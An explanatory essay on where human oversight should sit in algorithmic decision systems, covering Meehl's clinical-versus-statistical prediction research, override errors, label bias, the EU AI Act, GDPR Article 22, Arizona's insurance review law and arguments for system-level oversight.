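# Where human oversight belongs in systems built to compensate for the limits of human judgement

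## What these systems do and which assumption about trust they reverse

Human oversight of an automated system means that people keep the power to decide what it is for, check what it produces, correct it and switch it off. Lawmakers and designers usually provide for these powers because machines can go wrong. But organisations adopt some machine learning systems (programs that derive their rules from past data instead of a programmer's instructions) because people were doing the task badly. They had too much to read, contradicted one another or could not act fast enough. If an organisation then puts a person in charge of every output, it may bring back the weakness the system was meant to remove. This problem arises in medicine, courts, aviation, public services and sport.

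A *decision support* system advises a person, who makes the decision. In *case-level review*, a person examines the system's output on an individual case before it takes effect. In *autonomous operation*, the output takes effect without that review. An *override* is a decision to replace the system's output, or a person's action, with a different one.

### The human limits

The most obvious limit of human judgement is the volume it can handle. An algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a careful person needs several minutes for one, as Meyer (2024) points out in *Doing AI*. At five minutes each, reviewing 3,000 applications an hour would take 250 people.

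Other decisions involve more variables than anyone can weigh. A model used in cancer care may draw on hundreds of thousands of molecular and genetic factors, more than any doctor could combine by reading them. Sometimes people have too little time to decide. High-frequency trading systems send orders within fractions of a second, before a person could take in the price.

Human judges are also inconsistent. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces an example in which three skilled judges read the same first interviews and predicted which people would make progress. Their predictions had no validity, and the judges did not agree with one another. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, and *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) cites this consistency as the reason statistical models frequently outperform experts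 in selection and prediction.

How easily managers can see the harm done by human review depends on which human limit the system compensates for. When people can't handle the volume or speed, review makes the queue grow or loses the trade, and managers can at least ask how much delay it is worth. The harm stays hidden in systems that compensate for poor weighing of information or inconsistency, because a reviewer fits easily into the process and the decisions may look more careful but be worse.

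### Statistical against expert prediction

The idea that a formula might correct experts is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe it was the first to compare a formula's predictions with those of experts. Burgess took 21 recorded facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Two of the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, compared with 76% for the count, but only 30% and 51% of the time when they predicted failure, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also classed some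 men as "doubtful", whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of combining facts about a person into a forecast. In the *clinical* method, an expert combines them informally, in the head. The *statistical* or *mechanical* method uses a fixed procedure that gives the same result whoever applies it. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria were, and in all but one the statistical forecasts were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its published statistics were inflated.

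Meehl thought that judges could see which features of a case mattered but could not combine them well, and the disagreeing judges from the interview study illustrate this. They rated specific features of a case fairly reliably. When researchers combined those ratings in a crude index, it correlated with the outcome at 0.52 in a new sample of 47 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When the same judges combined the same material by impression, they did no better than chance.

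Meehl was careful not to generalize too far, since nearly all of his studies tested predictions of one of three things: success in training or schooling, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. He also complained that the studies revealed little about individual clinicians. Only five scored clinicians separately, so nobody could tell whether a few of them consistently beat the equation.

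After forty years of further studies, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the literature in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many separate studies. They included 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons, published in English since the 1920s. Each study predicted health or human behaviour and reported at least one human and one mechanical forecast for the same people. They excluded studies in which the formula had information that the clinician lacked, and comparisons in which clinicians could skip the hard cases while the formula had to predict for everyone. They kept studies in which the clinician had extra information, as was the case in most of them.

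For each study they took the median difference between the human and mechanical forecasts, and they counted it as decisive only if it reached 0.1 on a common scale, roughly the difference between getting 50% and 60% of forecasts right. By this standard, according to Grove and Meehl's 1996 summary, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. The full report puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%. It gives ranges for the counts because they varied with the analysis. The formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. The 1996 figures, 47% and 6%, are the ones in these ranges most favourable to the formula.

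Even the count least favorable to the formula is lopsided, though it includes many ties. Grove and Meehl would count a tie in the formula's favor because it is usually cheaper, but lower cost is not evidence of greater accuracy. Experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to the clinicians' accuracy, and their eight wins were not concentrated in any field where prediction might be left to them.

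*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) offers a reason why the result is so persistent. It argues that the statistical rule wins almost by definition when the possible outcomes are few, the data are machine-readable and success is judged by average accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 parole applicants have identical records and 70 of them would keep to the terms of release. A rule that forecasts success for all 100 is right 70 times. A parole board that correctly senses that 30 will fail, but has only the same record to go on, picks 30 more or less at random. It can expect to be right about 49 of the 70 it passes and 9 of the 30 it rejects. That makes 58 correct forecasts, twelve fewer than the rule, because the board treated identical cases differently.

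The board can do better than the rule only if it has *private information*, facts about a case that the person has and the system does not. Suppose an interview lets the board pick out 20 of the 30 failures while raising 5 false alarms. The board is then right 85 times and comfortably beats the rule. The research therefore leaves room for people to contribute, but in most of the settings studied, whatever extra they knew did not make up for the accuracy they lost in combining the facts.

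### The reversal and the trouble with overrides

Law and policy mostly assume the opposite, that the machine is fallible and the person is there to catch its errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies, citing the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and the oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) mentions good reasons for such rules, including dignity, legitimacy, accountability and the greater trust people place in a system when they know a human is involved. It also notes that the safeguard works only if people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, and studies have found them poor at it.

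The systems described here turn the picture around. Human judgement is the known weakness and the machine is the correction. This is a claim about which of two fallible things to trust more on a given task, and it leaves plenty of room for the machine to be wrong. But it changes what an override means. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, put the difficulty plainly: a person with the last word may add private information, or may reintroduce the very biases and mistakes that led to the algorithm's adoption. (In the courts they studied, most judges' overrides made matters worse and a minority's improved them.)

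The example of the hundred applicants illustrates both possibilities. The board that guesses makes 30 overrides, of which 9 are corrections and 21 are *false reversals* (overrides that replace a correct output with a wrong one). The board with the useful interview makes 25 overrides, and only 5 are false reversals. The two boards look much the same from the outside, because on both, experienced people depart from the formula for reasons that seem good to them.

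Meehl had already reviewed a similar study by Melton, in which fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year results of 543 college students after interviewing each for 45 minutes or more. A formula using only an aptitude test score and high school rank had a smaller average error than the counsellors did. When counsellors saw the formula's forecast before making their own, their adjusted forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula's. That finding was only borderline statistically significant, so it is weak evidence on its own. Melton also found that poor forecasters did as well as good ones once they could use the formula.

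The study separates two effects that people often confuse when they praise teamwork between humans and machines. *Augmentation* means that a person performs better with the system than without it, as the weak counsellors did. *Synergy* means that the pair performs better than either the person or the system alone, and the study found no sign of this among the counsellors. According to Meyer, a fairly consistent finding is that a person with an aid does no better than the better of the two alone. A hospital that reports improved diagnoses after giving its doctors an algorithm has shown augmentation, but it hasn't shown that the doctors should keep making the final decision.

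Someone assessing a parole case must turn the facts into one forecast, so if the formula and the expert disagree, that person must choose between them. Grove and Meehl had often heard that sensible professionals use both methods and need not choose, and they thought this evaded the issue.

### What the reversal does not license

A system that is more accurate on average can still be worse on some cases. In Burgess's data, the psychiatrists were somewhat more reliable than the count when they forecast success, but much worse at forecasting failure. A single overall score would not show this difference, nor would it reveal a rare kind of case on which the system fails badly. A person who recognises that kind of case may be right to overrule the system, even if it is more accurate than they are on every other kind.

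The research is also limited to forecasts with a short list of possible outcomes, where a scorer can later mark each answer right or wrong. Predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend is one example. However accurate such forecasts become, they cannot settle whether the state should hold a man who has a 30% chance of reoffending.

The measured task may also be the wrong one. One well-known model was meant to direct extra care to the sickest patients, but it learned from data that used the cost of past treatment as a proxy for severity of illness. Health services had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model ranked the white patients higher. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this. Someone had to notice that cost was a poor proxy for need, and a human critic was better placed to do that than the system.

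A subtler problem is that human judgement often produced the *labels*, the recorded answers from which a system learns. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study by Wittman, who scored psychiatric patients on 30 variables to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. Staff psychiatrists supplied many of the ratings, some of them highly interpretive, and Wittman set the weights by judgement. Even with these impressionistic inputs, the scale predicted much better than the psychiatrists did. Among patients who went into remission, it was right for 90%, against 52% for the psychiatrists. But a staff meeting also decided how well each patient had done, so a prediction counted as correct if it agreed with the staff's opinion of the result. If the staff had shared a mistaken idea of recovery, predictions that matched that mistake would have counted as correct.

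Suppose each human label equals the truth, plus a bias *b* that all the labellers share, plus a random error that varies with the labeller and the day. If *n* people label the same case independently, the random part of their average has variance σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one person's random error. This variance shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but *b* does not change. A model that learns from many human labels can therefore be far more consistent than any of the labellers and just as biased. The reversal of trust is well founded where human errors are random, but where people share an error, the model may reproduce it and make it seem more objective.

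Human decisions can also determine which labels exist. Angelova and colleagues explain that bail records show pretrial misconduct only for defendants whom judges released. Nobody observes what the detained defendants would have done, so a model trained on the records without correction learns only from those who were released.

The problem now affects the training of advanced AI systems, where human assessments of a model's answers help shape its later behaviour. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls human assessors the emerging weak link because, as outputs grow longer and more complex, hurried assessors make errors that training builds into the system, and they may reward answers that only look good. Checking the finished system against more judgements of the same kind would not reveal these errors.

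### Where oversight can sit

People can exercise control over these systems at several points, and they may be well suited to one and badly suited to another. The phrase "a human in the loop" wrongly suggests that there is only one such point.

Before a system is used, people choose its goal, its labels and the range of cases it may handle. They also set thresholds, such as the level of risk at which it recommends detention. Meyer stresses that organisations leave many of these choices unspecified, although each one affects every later output. A badly chosen threshold can do more harm than a careless reviewer because it applies to everybody. But the people who set it can spend weeks on the decision and test it on past cases, which a reviewer with a queue of cases cannot do.

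During use, a person may review an output, override it, or take over the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds other interventions, such as changing the system's inputs or passing the problem to someone else. The system may also hand selected cases to a person under a stated rule, which is called *deferral*. Reviewing is hard, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

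After a system has been used, auditors can look for patterns that no single case reveals, and the people affected can appeal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the human agreed with the system, to check whether the human was just rubber-stamping. Appeals need somebody who can correct the decision. The same work cites a case in which a person was denied food rations at an Indian shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal. The case lacked *accountability*, the duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences.

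Finally, somebody can have the power to suspend the system. Unlike an override, suspension is based on a judgement about how the system behaves in general, and it affects all cases at once. This power, together with control over the goal, limits, thresholds, monitoring and correction, makes up *system-level oversight*. An organisation can have strong system-level oversight without reviewing individual cases, or it can have a reviewer on every case but nobody with the authority to withdraw a failing system.

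There are four competing positions on how to use these points. The most familiar is that a person should decide every case, with the system as an adviser. The second is that the system should decide, with people overseeing it as a whole. The third is to divide the cases, so that the system handles those it does well and defers the rest to a person. The fourth reverses the usual check by having the system monitor the person and warn or override them when they seem about to make a mistake.

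They disagree about whether human overrides correct more errors than they add, and whether a reviewer can notice when the system is wrong, particularly if it is nearly always right. They also disagree about who should be held responsible for a wrong decision when the person named as the decision-maker had little power to prevent it.

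## The case for a person deciding every case

The most familiar position on oversight is that a person should decide every case. People who hold it can accept Meehl's finding that a formula forecasts better than an expert, because they regard the forecast as only one part of the decision. The American Medical Association took this position in August 2026 with a framework that insists on a central role for doctors in patient care, as Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

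### What a forecast leaves open

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defend the position in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases and health records. They reserve for clinicians the choice of treatments, tests and follow-up that suit the patient's goals and circumstances. They argue that this choice has no single correct answer, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept.

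In *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, Parsons describes two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, at the risk of incontinence and changes to sexual function, or have regular tests and treat the tumour only if it grows. In a study of more than 82,000 men with early-stage disease, fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer within 15 years whether they chose treatment or monitoring, although it spread about twice as often in the monitored men. Marcus is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat than the tumour, and he has seen radiation leave a friend diminished. His doctor recommends monitoring, and he is relieved.

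Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether to treat the cancer, because the decision also depends on how bad the patient would find the treatment compared with the spread. Let *p* be the probability that the cancer will spread without treatment, *L* how bad the patient would find that, and *C* how bad he would find the treatment and its side effects. If treatment always prevented the spread, he should have it when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose *p* is 10% for both men. If Marcus would find a spread twenty times as bad as the treatment, his threshold is 5% and he should have the treatment. If Tomás, who may die of heart failure first, would find it only four times as bad, his threshold is 25% and he should wait.

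The research on forecasting therefore counts less against this position. Overriding the system over values cannot be a false reversal, because no output is correct or incorrect about how much Marcus should mind living with a tumour. But this defence covers only how outcomes are weighed. A doctor who privately doubts the diagnosis and overrules the system because "this patient is different" is making her own forecast, so the evidence about expert forecasts fully applies to her.

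A sceptic could also reply that none of this requires a doctor, since *C* and *L* belong to the patient and a system could ask him about them. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a study in which physicians compared a Google system called AMIE with human physicians in 159 simulated consultations. AMIE received favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaints in 97% of cases and for taking a medical history in 85%, while the human physicians received them in 50% of cases for each. A simulated patient does not really dread cancer, so this is weak evidence about conversations like the one Marcus had. But it makes it harder to assume that only a person can find out what a patient cares about.

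Parsons and Rodman's argument relies less on what the doctor knows. They describe the clinician's lasting role as accountability, "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". This ownership, they add, is real only while the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out. In their view, a doctor who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again will weigh the options differently from a system that has no stake in the result.

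A clinician's stake in the outcome may not work in the patient's favour. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she overrules the tool, she has to document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy, and if she is wrong she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis. She therefore has a reason to order a biopsy that she thinks her patient doesn't need.

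### The individual and the target

People can have a complaint about a decision even when the forecast behind it was sound. Of the hundred parole applicants with identical records, 70 would keep to the terms of release. If a rule refused parole to anyone with a 30% risk of failure, the state would hold all 70 because of what other men with the same record had done. Human experts also generalise from past cases, so this problem is not unique to machines. But each of the 70 can reasonably claim that somebody should look at him, consider what the record omits, and give him reasons he can dispute. Disputing them is pointless unless the person listening has the power to change the result.

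The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Warn of AI-driven Medical Claim Denials, Urge Legislators to Act* (2025) argues that the review and denial of health insurance claims, some of them for life-changing treatment, should be left to physicians who can make nuanced judgements about each patient.

Individual attention can make outcomes less fair, however. Two judges can look closely at similar defendants and reach opposite results, so the outcome depends on which judge hears the case. The right to object does not obviously require a person to review the case in advance either, since an appeal also gives the objector somebody to persuade. Defenders of prior review can answer that an appeal puts the work on the person who has been harmed, who may be ill or in custody and may not know that anyone made a mistake. Their answer is strongest when the harm is quick and irreversible.

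A system may also be optimised for a measured target that leaves out what matters in a particular case. The health model that used past spending as a proxy for illness had this kind of fault, but it affected the whole system, so auditors could look for it at that level. Reviewing individual cases is more useful when the missing consideration varies from person to person. Parsons and Rodman point out that trials and guidelines lean towards the populations that researchers have studied. Many patients fall outside those populations because they have several illnesses, because of their social circumstances, or because they want something other than what the trial measured.

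Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician, similarly argues in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that automating diagnosis cannot settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or even wanted. He cites a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. A single trial, described in one sentence, can't explain why better diagnoses did so little for patients, but it is a good reason not to judge a medical system by its diagnoses alone.

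Facts such as whether a patient can afford a drug are private information only until someone records them. Once a clinic enters them in its database, the system can use them too. The argument from missing facts is therefore likely to weaken as records improve, but the arguments from values and from the right to be heard do not depend on the records.

### The EU AI Act

Lawmakers have written parts of this view into law, though less of it than people often suppose. The EU's AI Act imposes its oversight duties on *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in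 use. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
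- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Monitoring and stopping the system are forms of system-level oversight. Point (d) gives the overseer a power over individual cases but does not oblige her to examine every output. Only paragraph 5 requires case-level review. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, and bars the deployer (the organisation using the system) from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Outside remote biometric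 identification, Article 14 therefore allows most outputs to take effect without human review, provided that a capable person is monitoring the system and can intervene.

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions. Paragraph 2 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Paragraph 3, which activeMind.legal's *Article 26* reproduces in full, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources in carrying out the oversight measures. None of these three paragraphs sets a minimum number of staff or a minimum time per case.

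Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, apply these duties to hospitals. They conclude that clinicians cannot effectively oversee or override a system unless they understand its capabilities, limits and likely errors, so hospitals will have to train them. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act.

Hospitals now have longer to prepare, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the start of the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices as an example of Annex I products. Operators of systems in use before those dates come under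 the rules only if they significantly change the design afterwards. But if a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes closer to requiring a person in every case. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest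 the decision. Whoever intervenes must therefore be able to consider an objection and change the outcome.

An obvious way for a company to get around the word "solely" is to have an employee act on a score produced by a machine. The EU Court of Justice considered a version of this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit information agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise be left without adequate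 protection, because the agency would not count as a decision-maker and the bank could not explain how the agency had calculated the score. They also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit significant automated decisions as long as the organisation informs people about them and enables those people to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, British law now requires human involvement only after the decision is made, and only if the person affected objects.

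The same Act is clearer than the GDPR about what human involvement means. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

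### Insurance denials in Arizona

Arizona has gone furthest towards case-level review, but only for some decisions by health insurers. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer rejects a claim, or refuses advance approval for a treatment, on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The director must therefore be able to assess the patient's medical need afresh and reach a different answer.

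The Arizona House passed an earlier draft that would have banned any use of artificial intelligence to deny such claims. The enacted law does not mention AI. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes it as stopping insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. That description is fair, but the law also bars a medical director from merely adopting the recommendation of a nurse or an outside consultant. An insurer may still let software gather the records and recommend a denial.

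The law added to duties that Arizona insurers already had. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* summary, a medical director with an active Arizona licence already had to put a refusal of advance approval in writing, explain it and sign it, and patients can seek an expedited review, an initial appeal and an external independent review. Lawmakers evidently thought a signature and a right of appeal were not enough, and wanted the doctor to think about the case first.

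### The reviewer who only signs

Critics of mandatory review doubt that any statute can achieve this. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes what may happen instead. US health insurers process more than 5 billion payment claims a year, and at a large insurer an AI-assisted system may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, glance over the others for irregularities and approve the batch, and the software records a name and a time. Knight was writing for a company that sells software to insurers, so her account illustrates the worry but doesn't show how common the practice is. Still, a reviewer could easily fall into it, because agreeing takes a second while overruling the system requires a written justification. Automation bias also inclines reviewers to agree.

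If this happens, a patient who is harmed is worse off than under an openly automated system. Nobody has weighed the patient's circumstances, but the file records that a doctor did, so anyone who appeals must argue against what looks like a medical opinion.

Defenders of case-level review can reply that this arrangement already falls short of the law. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present. He notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines apply the same reasoning to high-risk classification, so a system does not leave the category just because someone who cannot in fact overturn its output has been added. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities on Article 22 rule out token gestures and call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The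 insurer's decisions therefore remain legally automated even when an employee signs them in batches. Parsons and Rodman would agree, since a doctor who no longer reasons about a decision does not, in their sense, own it.

The reply is sound as a reading of the law, but it is difficult to enforce. Someone can have every power in Article 14 and never use it. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether the deployer assigned and trained somebody, and that procedure is a poor guide to whether that person could step in. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams at some firms, when asked about oversight, point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that clear standards for when oversight is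 "effective" are still lacking. A low rate of overrides does not show whether oversight is effective either, because if a system is right 99 times in 100, a conscientious reviewer will agree with it almost as often as one who never reads the file.

Reviewers' time is easier to check than their attention, and requiring a person to decide every case fails when they have too little of it. If an insurer's system makes 4,000 recommendations a day and five people review them in eight-hour shifts, each reviewer handles 800 cases and has 36 seconds for each. Even with full legal authority, they couldn't weigh a patient's circumstances in that time. At ten minutes a case, the insurer would need 84 reviewers.

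Now suppose that only 200 of the 4,000 recommendations are denials on medical grounds. Five doctors could give each of those ten minutes and have time left over. Arizona's law is workable largely because it doesn't cover approvals, and an insurer that wrongly approves a treatment mostly harms its own finances. In other fields, reviewing only one kind of decision isn't enough. A court that reviewed only decisions to detain would miss the dangerous defendants whom the system wrongly recommended for release, and the harm would fall on people outside the courtroom.

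Someone who believes a person must decide every case can still insist that the organisation hire the 84 reviewers or make fewer decisions, which is reasonable when the stakes are high and delay does little harm. An organisation that can do neither should stop claiming that a person decides. If its decisions significantly affect people in the EU, they must then fit one of the three exceptions in Article 22, and the organisation needs another way to catch the system's mistakes.

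## The case for overseeing the system instead of each decision

An insurer whose reviewers have only 36 seconds for each case needs another way to catch its system's mistakes. It could let the outputs take effect without prior review and rely on system-level oversight, in which people control the system as a whole.

Two groups support overseeing the system instead of each decision. One trusts a system that has proved better than people at the task, and sees little point in having people check each of its decisions. The other doubts that reviewers can do what the law requires of them, and wants institutions to prove that both a system and its oversight work before anyone uses the system.

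### When the system has proved better than people

Advocates of automation argue that people should keep high-stakes decisions until a system makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert, and should then leave it to work alone. People tend to stop checking a system that is right most of the time, so its remaining mistakes go through. They stay alert when a system is obviously poor, and an almost perfect one leaves them little to catch. The dangerous systems are those in between, which people trust but which still fail often enough to do harm.

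The system's margin over experts matters because its performance can slip after launch. If experts get 5 cases in 100 wrong and the system gets 4 wrong, a small, unnoticed decline would cancel the benefit. If the system gets only 1 wrong, its error rate would have to grow fivefold to cancel it.

An organisation can limit the harm from automated mistakes by automating only the outcome that does least harm when it is wrong. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about 2 million injury claims a year, designed a system in 2018 that could accept straightforward claims but could not decline any, and passed the rest to staff. The system's mistakes might cost the scheme money, but they could not deprive an injured person of cover. Staff had been accepting about 96% of claims, so most of the old reviews had only delayed acceptance.

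In medicine, some systems now seem to outperform people, at least on simulated cases. Gupta's Hindustan Times article cites a 2026 study in which an autonomous system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated health records, compared with 78.1% for physicians. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) goes further and points to complex reasoning tasks on which AI alone can outperform people assisted by the same AI. If that held in practice, the doctor's review would make the results worse.

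The BMJ article does not recommend that hospitals remove the doctor. It acknowledges that such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and calls for studies of patients in live settings, of which there are few. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. A device can be accurate without an outcome trial, but there is usually too little evidence to justify automating a medical decision on the grounds that the system is proven.

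### When nobody has shown that the reviewer helps

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II thinks that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians to use each recommendation safely. Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) makes the fullest case against this reliance. It examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human contribution to be meaningful. Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies require, and that most of the research suggests people cannot.

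Green thinks, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge did in 1983, that people are badly placed to check a machine that outperforms them. Judging whether a forecast is good can be harder than making one, especially if the system's reasoning is unclear. Green accepts that training and better design may help but doubts they can remove the problem.

Green adds that a weak safeguard can be worse than none. Once a policy includes human oversight, an agency can feel justified in adopting a poor algorithm, and its leaders and suppliers can blame a junior official when something goes wrong. Even a perfect reviewer cannot fix an unjust use of an algorithm. He thinks police facial recognition is such a use, because it would extend surveillance even if every match were correct.

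Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. The agency must first check whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that it should be banned however accurate the algorithm is. If not, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone only when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

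Green wants evidence of how well a person and an algorithm work together. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, and then run experiments with the officials who will use the system. The agency would publish the results with its justification, and an elected or otherwise accountable body would have to approve the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep records of overrides and look for patterns such as racial disparities.

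Green's proposal would be slow, and he offers it only for high-stakes uses. It also puts the burden of proof on people who propose a human reviewer, whereas most laws rest on the assumption that human review works.

A *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues raises similar doubts about human review in health care. In their summary, reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), they describe it as more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. Clinicians lack the time to question AI outputs, and a reviewer who sees one patient at a time will miss harms that fall on particular groups. In many poorer countries, where doctors have very large patient loads, a safeguard that needs someone constantly available may even add risk. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to govern these systems and be able to suspend harmful ones, and liability to move from clinicians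 to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They would still keep clinicians involved, with AI as "one voice in clinical deliberation".

The two groups therefore disagree about what to do when the evidence is missing. Supporters of automation would wait for the system to improve and then hand over the decision. Green and the *Lancet* article might reject the system altogether, and would not consider high accuracy enough reason to use it.

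### What the overseers control

Both groups need the same practical tools, starting with a defined range of permitted cases. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital committee approve the system's intended use, prohibited uses, eligible patients and the data it depends on before launch. The committee should also name the clinician answerable for the service. Its decisions must be specific enough for software or staff to enforce, such as "adults with diabetes and no previous eye disease" rather than "suitable patients", which leaves the choice to whoever is on duty.

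The next tool is a validation threshold, a level of performance that the system must reach before the hospital may use it. The hospital should set the threshold before seeing the results. It should also test the system on its own patients, because a system can do well where it was developed and badly elsewhere. For example, many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's records in 2021, it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

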